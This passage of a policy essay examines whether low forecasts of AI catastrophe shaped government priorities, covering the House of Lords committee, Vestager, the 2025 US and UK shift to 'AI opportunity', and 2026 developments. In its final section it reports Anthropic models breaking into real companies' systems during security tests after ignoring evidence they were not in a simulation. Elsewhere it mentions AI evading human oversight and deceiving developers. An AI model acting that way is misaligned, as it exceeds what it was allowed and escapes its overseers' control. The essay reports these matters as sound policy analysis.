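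The flight record did not support the managers' figure. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of such a record was 79%, and even at a risk of 12% per flight it was about 5%. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimates.

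Managers also misread warnings. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. This was complacency in the full sense, because managers relaxed a precaution their own engineers had good evidence for keeping.

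An AI company's managers have similar reasons to prefer a low estimate, since a delay costs money and most of the harm from a mistake would fall on others. They may also get less evidence that their estimate was too low. NASA's engineers could inspect damaged seals after each flight, but a company may never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack. However, a company that publishes its test methods lets outsiders criticise them, as Walsh did with OpenAI's statistics.

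Walsh observed that a company studying its own model has an apparent conflict of interest, while independent researchers may not get access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards. RAND was independent of the developers but had to work with models that refused its questions. OpenAI could provide an unrestricted model but was judging its own product, although it hired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to write the tasks and grade the answers. Peppin and colleagues noted that Gryphon had also helped with RAND's study, so the two results were less independent of each other than they seemed.

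Active Site's trial came closer to a solution. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, partly funded the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. But the researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial began, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. These rules made it hard for anyone to adjust the result afterwards, but they did not commit the companies to pay for another trial when their next models arrived.

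## Low estimates cited for giving AI catastrophe less priority

Officials have limited time and money, so a low estimate of one danger can be a good reason to work on another. A minister who thinks AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity may decide to concentrate on fraud or discrimination instead. The estimate is often one of several reasons for such a decision. It counts as a *reason* if a higher estimate would have changed the priority, and as a *later justification* if the official had already chosen the priority and would have kept it regardless.

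Outsiders can't observe what an official would have done with a different estimate, but they can check when the official set the priority and how the official has defended it since. If the priority is older than the estimate, the estimate did not cause it. An official who later defends the same priority with a different argument probably never relied much on the estimate.

### The House of Lords committee's reasoning

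The best-documented case is *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on what the British government should do about language models over the following three years. After hearing 41 expert witnesses and reviewing over 900 pages of written submissions, the committee concluded that it was "almost certain" that existential risks, meaning global threats to human life, would not appear within three years, and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. It said that the government should keep monitoring these risks, but that this must not distract it from AI's opportunities and from more limited, immediate risks. The executive summary went further and called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", a word that does not appear in the seven paragraphs that assess the risk.

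The committee considered how people might hand important systems over to highly capable AI and then lose control of it. It found that no existing system could pose such a risk. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute said that the models' abilities were "meaningfully different" from those an AI would need to pose such a risk.

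The computer scientist Stuart Russell was less reassuring. He testified that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". They could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, an ability he thought an AI would need to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to develop it.

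This evidence supports the three-year judgement much better than the ten-year one. The committee gave only one probability relevant to the longer period, a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, taken from surveys of people in the industry. If people can lose control only of AI at least that capable, and would not always lose it, the ten-year risk should be below 10%. This inference is reasonable, but its starting point is weak. Neither the seven paragraphs nor their footnotes cite the XPT.

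### What "remote chance" covers

The committee described the likelihood of existential risks as "non-zero" and added "remote chance" in brackets. British intelligence analysts give such phrases fixed meanings on a scale set out in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The table shows what the committee's words would mean on that scale.

| Committee's judgement | Meaning on the scale | Chance that the risk appears |
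|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" not to appear within three years | About 95% or more | Up to about 5% |
| "Highly likely" not to appear within ten years | About 80–90% | About 10–20% |
| "Remote chance" of appearing, with no date | Up to about 5% | Up to about 5% |

These judgements contradict each other, because an event cannot be more likely to happen within ten years than to happen at all. The committee probably meant a ten-year risk well below 10%, but a reader can't tell how far below.

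Someone could also truthfully call a catastrophe "almost certain" not to happen while giving it a much higher probability than forecasters have. A 5% risk, for example, would be 50,000 times the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 and 250 times the AI experts' median, and it would alarm both groups.

Analysts who use this scale also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending partly on how good their information is and how fast the situation is changing. The committee did not rate its confidence in its judgements on existential risk. If it had written "highly likely, with low confidence", it would have warned ministers that the ten-year judgement might not last.

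A bigger gap in the committee's reasoning is that it did not combine the number of possible deaths with a probability. It mentioned estimates of 2 to 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war and over 7 billion from a biological extinction event. Even a 1% chance of extinction, which is well within "remote", amounts to 82 million expected deaths. The committee could still be right to put other work first if nobody knows how to reduce the risk, but it did not argue this.

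### Other reasons for the committee's priorities

The committee wanted a change of emphasis for several reasons. It thought ministers had "pivoted too far" towards high-stakes safety, and feared that Britain would miss AI's commercial benefits and come to depend on foreign companies. It also wanted faster action against cyberattacks, images of child abuse and disinformation.

Its chair, Baroness Stowell, gave another reason when the House of Lords debated the findings that November. She said there had been a "power struggle" in the technology industry over existential risk, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Members had tried to work out where each warning came from so that they would not help a few companies concentrate their power. Large developers could benefit from talk of extinction if it led to rules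 that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

Businesses also stood to gain from low estimates. Blunsom worked for an AI developer, and the committee's sources for the claim that existential risk was a distraction included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

Some evidence also suggests that the committee leaned towards optimism before it heard the witnesses. Lord Griffiths, a member, recalled that its specialist adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, had urged members at the outset to stay focused on the positive. Griffiths had disagreed. The low estimate was therefore probably one reason among several. If the estimate had been higher, the committee would have struggled to call the concerns exaggerated, but it would probably still have asked for more computing power and faster action on cybercrime.

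Safety was probably not crowding out other work, at least in terms of money. In the government's reply to the committee, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), put public investment in British AI since 2014 at more than £3.5 billion. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023 to test advanced models, accounted for £100 million of this, or less than 3%. Ministers' time is also limited, and how they divided it is harder to measure.

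### Mandatory tests for smaller catastrophes

The committee wanted more precautions against disasters short of extinction. It used the definition of "catastrophic" from Britain's National Risk Register, which is more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. The XPT's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 820,000 times as many deaths. The committee considered AI-assisted biological or chemical attacks, destructive cyber tools and failures of essential services such as electricity. It judged such catastrophes unlikely within three years but did not rule them out.

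Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told members that experts had no agreed warning signs for such an event, unlike for pandemics. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of possible routes to catastrophe and their warning signs as an immediate priority. It also called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk, high-impact models, saying that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve".

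Those tests could also reduce existential risk, since a test that detects a model evading its operators' control is useful whether the model could kill a thousand people or everyone. If the government had accepted every recommendation, Britain might have been better protected against extinction than before.

The committee also hoped that concerns about existential risk would decline as "responsible development increases". That depends on developers taking precautions, which the committee did not trust them to do voluntarily. A minister who quoted "exaggerated" to argue against mandatory tests would be rejecting one of the measures that could make development more responsible.

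The government neither adopted nor disputed the estimate of existential risk, and it did not claim that the risk was small. Donelan replied that it took AI risks, including catastrophic ones, "very seriously", and that the AI Safety Institute would study loss of control. She accepted that some binding rules would eventually be necessary but would not "rush to regulate" before officials understood the risks and the possible remedies.

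### Lord Strasburger's objection

The debate took place on 21 November 2024, after a Labour government had taken office. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Strasburger told the House that the committee's judgement about the next three years was "not very reassuring" for anyone who expected to be alive after that. He counted seven paragraphs out of 259 on existential risk and inferred that the committee had not taken it very seriously. He argued that even a very low probability does not justify relying on hope, because people get no second chance after such a disaster. He quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who had compared spending on protection against catastrophes to buying fire insurance for a house.

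Strasburger was right that a low risk over three years is a poor reason to neglect a danger that could come later, especially if safety research takes longer than that. But he left out the committee's more relevant judgement about the risk over ten years. The inquiry looked only three years ahead, which also partly explains the small number of paragraphs. The insurance comparison supports spending something, but homeowners also consider what a policy costs and covers.

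Strasburger asked what the government was doing about the risk that humans would lose control of AI. Lord Vallance, the science minister and a former chief scientific adviser, replied that experts hotly debated the existential threat. He quoted the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who calls such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and Geoffrey Hinton, who says it is time to confront the danger, without siding with either. He said officials in a central risk unit would monitor AI risks, including whether "autonomous harm" might emerge in the long term.

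Vallance also promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models, but on mandatory safety testing he called the existing voluntary approach "the correct one". Like Donelan, he did not use a low estimate to justify doing less. Stowell, closing the debate, denied that the committee had treated risk lightly, but said the opportunities should drive policy while the government reduced risks along the way.

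### The judgements in December 2026

The committee's three-year period ends in February 2027. By December 2026, no AI-driven event had killed more than 1,000 people in Britain, and there had been no existential catastrophe. The financial part of the threshold is harder to check, because cyberattacks spread losses across many organisations and attackers rarely reveal how much AI helped them. The committee was also inconsistent about whether financial damage alone would meet the threshold. It wrote "and/or" between deaths and damage in one paragraph, but its conclusion referred to thousands of deaths *and* tens of billions in damage. If the threshold requires both, the committee's judgement has clearly held up so far.

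This success is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because three years would probably have passed without a catastrophe even if the chance of one had been 5%. It is even weaker evidence about the ten-year judgement, which runs until 2034.

Developments in AI provide better evidence about that judgement. The committee correctly expected that much more capable models might arrive within three years. By spring 2026, an Anthropic model could usually complete software tasks that take a person about three hours. Doing such tasks is far from planning how to overcome human resistance, but it is progress on the weakness Russell described. A government that still relies on the 2024 judgement should ask witnesses the same questions again.

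Concern has not declined as hoped. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned in a lecture of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax quoted the warning in a debate on 8 January 2026, recorded in Hansard (2026), and asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, helped him prepare the speech, so the speech is weak evidence of wider opinion. But several other peers raised the same danger, and some complained that the promised law had still not appeared.

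Three weeks later, the minister Baroness Lloyd gave no date for any legislation. She said in Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) that the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had tested more than 30 models. One of its priorities was to track abilities that could help AI evade human control. Officials were thus attending to a danger that the committee had called exaggerated, but companies still did not face the mandatory tests the committee had wanted.

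### Margrethe Vestager on extinction and discrimination

In June 2023, Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's competition chief and a leading figure in its technology policy, told the BBC that the risk of extinction from AI might exist, "but I think the likelihood is quite small". She saw discrimination by AI trained on biased data as a more pressing concern, for example if banks used it to decide on mortgages.

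Vestager's comparison of likelihoods is hard to dispute, because biased systems already existed. But to decide which danger deserves more effort, a government would also have to consider how many people each could harm, how badly, and what its rules could prevent. Vestager could reasonably have argued that regulators knew how to test a lending system for bias but not how to prevent extinction.

The European Union set its priorities before Vestager gave her estimate. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that the Commission did not include societal collapse among the risks of AI in documents from 2021. AlgorithmWatch campaigns on the present harms of automated systems, so it has a reason to stress this, but the dates suggest that Vestager's estimate did not create the policy. The estimate was a later justification for the Commission's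 policy, though it may have been Vestager's sincere reason for keeping that policy when others were calling for a change. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, adopted the language of existential risk only three months after the estimate, so a senior colleague's low estimate did not commit the whole institution.

Vestager later gave a different argument for the same order of priorities. In an interview for Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* (2024), she described AI decisions about people's jobs, loans and medical treatment as "individual existential risks". She argued that dealing with these first would give governments a much better chance of handling threats to humanity. This argument works even if extinction is fairly likely, which suggests that her priorities did not depend on a low estimate. It is plausible for skills that both tasks require, such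 as inspecting AI systems and enforcing rules against large companies, but weaker for dangers such as engineered viruses, because regulators learn little about them by checking loan decisions.

### Low estimates without a lower priority

Other officials have called catastrophe unlikely or uncertain and still given it attention. In a speech on 26 October 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said AI's risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. He reassured the public while asking governments and companies to take more precautions, and his government hosted an international summit on AI safety the following week.

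The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published before the summit, acknowledged that many experts thought a loss of control very unlikely. It nevertheless concluded that "regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". Taken literally, this goes too far, because a government could not afford to research every imaginable disaster. But research costs little compared with halting AI development, so a small probability can justify it.

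The Lords committee cited this discussion paper several times but disagreed with its priorities. Both the committee and the government accepted that experts disagreed and that existing systems could not cause an existential catastrophe. The government saw the disagreement as a reason to investigate, while the committee worried about what officials would neglect in the meantime.

In a background paper for a hearing, staff of a California State Assembly committee called the risks of the most advanced models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but warned that the consequences could be catastrophic or even existential. They contrasted these risks with the common, concrete harms of automated decision systems and asked how the legislature should weigh the two.

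## The 2025 shift from AI safety to AI opportunity

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first of a series of international AI summits, called the AI Safety Summit. At the third, in February 2025, the US vice president said he had not come to talk about safety. During 2025 the United States revoked its main federal order on AI risk, the United States and Britain both removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes, and the European Commission moved to drop or delay some of its AI rules. If reassuring forecasts make governments complacent, a shift this large should show signs of it, such as officials quoting a low estimate of the risk or changing policy soon after one was published.

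### A promise from 2023

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies that trained the largest AI models to give the government their safety test results. Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). His stated aim was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He objected to barriers to innovation and to "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI systems, and told officials to undo any agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way of this aim. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he did not name any policy that was hindering AI. He also did not mention catastrophic risk in the order.

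Trump had decided this long before he took office. According to Fortune (2024), he signalled soon after Biden signed the order that he would get rid of it. The Washington Times (2024) quotes his promise at an Iowa rally in December 2023 to cancel it "on Day One" and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform in July 2024, calling the order "dangerous" because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas".

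These dates rule out several of the best-known reassurances as causes. RAND's first uplift study and the House of Lords report both came out in early 2024, after Trump's promise. The XPT came early enough to have had an influence, since the Forecasting Research Institute published its results in the summer of 2023. But Trump objected to the order's politics and its effect on business, and he would have done so whatever the forecasters thought. A candidate who expected AI to kill millions of people would probably have promised a different safety order to replace Biden's. Trump may well have assumed, then, that the risk was low, but nothing connects that assumption to a published estimate.

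### Vance in Paris

At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He thought that such conferences were often too averse to risk, and that restricting AI now would paralyse a very promising technology and unfairly benefit established companies. The speech's one reassuring forecast was about jobs. He said that AI "will never replace human beings".

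JD Vance gave no estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in his speech at the Paris AI Summit (lmmx, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025). He said that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and factories, not by worrying about safety. Near the end, he compared AI to a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which was dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. He also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, 2025). Vance was arguing that governments had the wrong priorities, which someone can believe without thinking that AI is harmless.

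The United States declined to sign the summit's final statement, as Deseret News (2025) reported. It objected to too much caution. Britain also declined, but partly because its government thought the statement dealt too weakly with national security.

### New names for the testing institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) announced the new name and a new agreement with Anthropic, and emphasized economic growth. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". It would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, but not bias or freedom of speech.

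Kyle's letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later suggests that he had not been reassured. Kyle (2025) reported "a clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. He cited the growing danger as a reason for the institute's new focus. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he also said that AI's economic benefits were impossible "unless we can mitigate the risks".

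The critics quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* mostly feared that the institute would neglect discrimination. If they were right, the renaming shifted Britain's focus from everyday harms to the most severe ones, while a low forecast of catastrophe would justify the opposite shift. Britain's record on legislation is weaker, since ministers still had no date for their promised AI law in January 2026. But that delay is hard to attribute to a reassuring forecast, because the government had publicly described the danger as growing.

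On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained that earlier officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would still test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

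The word "demonstrable" is the closest thing to a judgement about probability in these American documents. Nobody has demonstrated that an AI system can permanently escape human control, so officials who follow the instruction strictly would put that danger last. But Lutnick also told the centre to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems, which requires some of the same skills as testing whether a model might deceive its developer.

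### State laws and the Action Plan

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. According to The Markup (2025), the few Republicans who first opposed it were worried about fake videos of real people, lost jobs and states' rights. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes the Democrat Maria Cantwell on robocalls and self-driving cars. These reasons for opposing the moratorium applied equally to senators who were certain that AI would never cause extinction and to those who were not.

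Three weeks later the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The body of the plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, describes AI as too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award federal funding, and to review old consumer-protection investigations that might burden AI companies.

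The same plan contains warnings that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including help with biological and nuclear weapons, and that technologists often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. The table lists what officials said about catastrophic risk at each step before August 2025.

| Date | Step | Main reasons given | Statement about severe risk |
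|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Republican promise to repeal the Biden order | Innovation, free speech | None |
| January 2025 | Trump's replacement order | Dominance, innovation, ideological bias | None |
| February 2025 | Vance's Paris speech | Growth, jobs, free speech | AI compared to a weapon, dangerous in the wrong hands |
| February 2025 | New name for the British institute | Growth, national security, crime | Dangerous capabilities are rising |
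| June 2025 | New name for the US institute | Innovation, national security | Tests should focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Dominance, innovation | New security risks may appear soon |

Nobody in these documents gives a probability of catastrophe or says that one is unlikely. This is only limited evidence that reassuring forecasts didn't drive the shift, because politicians often leave out what they take for granted. But officials who want to justify a cut usually quote any evidence that supports it, and by 2025 plenty of low estimates were available.

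### The European Union's delays

On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission used its work programme to withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It said it saw no prospect of an agreement among governments and the European Parliament. Officials had prepared the decision beforehand, so the speech can't have caused it, but they already knew that the new American administration disliked European technology rules.

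In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as systems that sort job applications or assess borrowers, were due to take effect in August 2026. The proposal would let them be delayed until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were late and that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025.

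The Commission delayed other rules but kept the AI Act's requirement, in effect since August 2025, that developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. This is good evidence about its motive, because officials who had become convinced that a catastrophe was very unlikely would have delayed that requirement first. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had also become less relaxed about the pace of AI. In May 2025 she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026.

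### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

White House officials offered explicit reassurance after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which many users found disappointing. Two days after the release, David Sacks, Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, 2025). He said the pessimists had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves its rivals behind, but the leading companies' models had similar abilities and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wrote that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

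Sacks's post is more about speed and the balance of power than about extinction, and he hedged it. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his warning that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". He is right that if several companies stay evenly matched, no single one can easily impose its will on the rest. But competition doesn't stop a criminal from misusing one of the models, and five companies can all lose control of similar systems as easily as one can.

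He also treated the test as more decisive than it was. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of a rapid take-off, set it in 2027, so an ordinary product launch in 2025 could not refute it. Suppose someone gave such a take-off a 20% chance. A modest model and a close race in August 2025 might be 70% likely if the take-off was coming and 90% likely if it wasn't. Seeing both should then lower the estimate to about 16%, which is a reason to worry slightly less. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* noted at the time that GPT-5 was exactly on trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, and warned that the launch would leave "people like Sacks having a false sense of security".

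This reassurance came too late to have caused most of the shift, since every step in the table had already happened. The belief could be older than the post, and Trump had made the holder of Sacks's job jointly responsible for preparing the Action Plan. But Sacks had supported the moratorium on state laws before GPT-5 was released, so its disappointing launch can't have been his reason.

Two later decisions are harder to rule out as effects of the August statements. In August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Someone who thinks human-level AI is far off should worry less about a rival's chips, so a reassuring forecast would help justify the sales. But Nvidia had announced in July that the government would allow its sales, so this decision also came before GPT-5. The second decision was to renew the attack on state AI laws.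 After Congress again failed to pass a moratorium on them, Trump signed an executive order against them on 11 December. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) gives the order's main rationale, that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies and weaken American leadership. The August statements may have made the White House more confident, but it had already wanted to block state laws in June.

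### China, growth, lobbying and politics

A change of government best explains the American timetable. Trump made the promise during his campaign and kept it on his first day. Distrust of the previous administration also shaped how his officials heard warnings about AI. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, said his impression was that people worried about catastrophe had been "useful idiots" for others who wanted to insert a political agenda into AI systems. An official who thinks this will discount a high forecast because of who is quoting it, so a lower forecast from the same people would have made little difference. But a recent change of government doesn't explain the shift in Britain, where Labour had been in office for seven months, or in Brussels, where von der Leyen was in her second term.

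Rivalry with China is prominent in the American documents. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) describes the plan as an attempt to achieve supremacy in the AI race with China. Krishnan later defined winning as having most of the world use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Competing for customers is a strong reason to avoid slow approvals. But Biden's officials had also competed with China, restricting chip exports while asking companies for safety tests, so rivalry alone can't explain the change in 2025. Rivalry can also be a reason for precaution, and the Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of export controls.

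Industry lobbying clearly influenced what officials attempted. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. The moratorium's defeat shows that their influence was limited. In Europe, the companies that asked for a pause got much of what they wanted, though the Commission had an independent reason to agree because the standards were late.

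Economic growth is the one motive that all three governments stated, and it can justify fewer precautions even if a government's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. The $10 billion testing programme in the earlier example breaks even at a 0.5% risk. If officials believe that the programme also delays $90 billion of growth, its total cost rises to $100 billion and it breaks even only at 5%. A government that had always put the risk at 2% would then drop the programme. Much of the argument in 2025 was of this type. Vance, Kyle and the Commission all talked about what caution costs or what AI could earn. They could agree on this even if they disagreed about the danger.

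### The case for the shift

Supporters saw the change as overdue. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech "a much-needed paradigm shift" from summits that had treated AI mainly as a safety problem. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting European precaution in favour of letting people innovate without permission. Both organisations favour free markets, but the argument that rules written for an immature technology may protect against the wrong dangers doesn't depend on their interests. Vance, like Baroness Stowell in the House of Lords, also suspected that large companies could use safety rules against smaller rivals.

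They can also argue that governments gave up less protection than the new vocabulary suggests. The American institute's agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were voluntary under Biden too. His Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules for large models in September 2024 but never finalised them. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, described the renamed centre as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

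The Action Plan proposed stronger measures against some dangers than Biden's administration had. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Biden's administration had set a similar requirement, but the new plan called for enforcement instead of voluntary promises. It also called for a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, recruitment of leading AI researchers into government, and preparations for responding to AI failures. Someone concerned about engineered viruses could reasonably have preferred these measures to the order Trump revoked.

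The defence is weaker on whether precautions are mandatory. The Biden order legally required developers to share test results with the government, while its replacement relies on agreements that companies can decline. If developers would bear only a small share of the harm from a disaster, they have the least reason to volunteer information when it matters most. Agencies can also ignore a plan's recommendations or run out of money to carry them out. The shift therefore weakened one precaution against severe risks and delayed others. Nobody knows what the tests would have found, so it is unclear whether this was a mistake, but the stated reasons for the shift include no risk assessment that could have justified it.

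### What moved policy back in 2026

If forecasts had driven the relaxation, one would expect higher risk forecasts to come before any return to precaution. There had been little return by February 2026, when India hosted the next summit as the AI Impact Summit, again without "safety" in the title.

The first sharp American intervention came on 12 June, when the government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Trump was still president, so a change of government can't explain it, and the latest LEAP survey was too recent for its results to have influenced it. An export control restricts foreigners' use of a particular model's capabilities, so the directive suggests that officials were reacting to capabilities they could already see. It fits the rivalry explanation just as well, because it applied only to foreigners. Krishnan, who had said that the idea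 of imminent human-level AI had been disproved, left the White House that month. The Jerusalem Post reports that he had been helping to create a national framework for regulating AI, so his view had not led him to oppose all federal rules.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signatories had access to models that the public did not. Two days later Anthropic began to disclose incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, and ignored evidence that they were not. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario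 Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

Incidents also prompted regulators to act. The Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, according to an October CBS News report. A year earlier, the Action Plan had directed officials to keep the agency's investigations from burdening AI companies.

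In November, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block dangerous training and make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Vance had made the same argument in Paris, that big companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves. Like Margrethe Vestager, Sacks kept his position but changed his argument. In August 2025 he had said that events had refuted the pessimists, and by late 2026 he was questioning the motives of one of the industry's leaders.

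Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which the White House tried to stop throughout 2025. Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. The third, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican supporter and would put government inspectors inside AI companies.

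Forecasts may have contributed indirectly. Superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact by the spring of 2026, and members of Congress may have heard about it. But the forecasters were watching the same models as everyone else, so nobody can fully separate the effect of their forecasts from that of the models themselves. The order of events suggests that capabilities and incidents mattered more than forecasts, as did voters in the case of the bills. None of the three bills was law in early December. Each would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.
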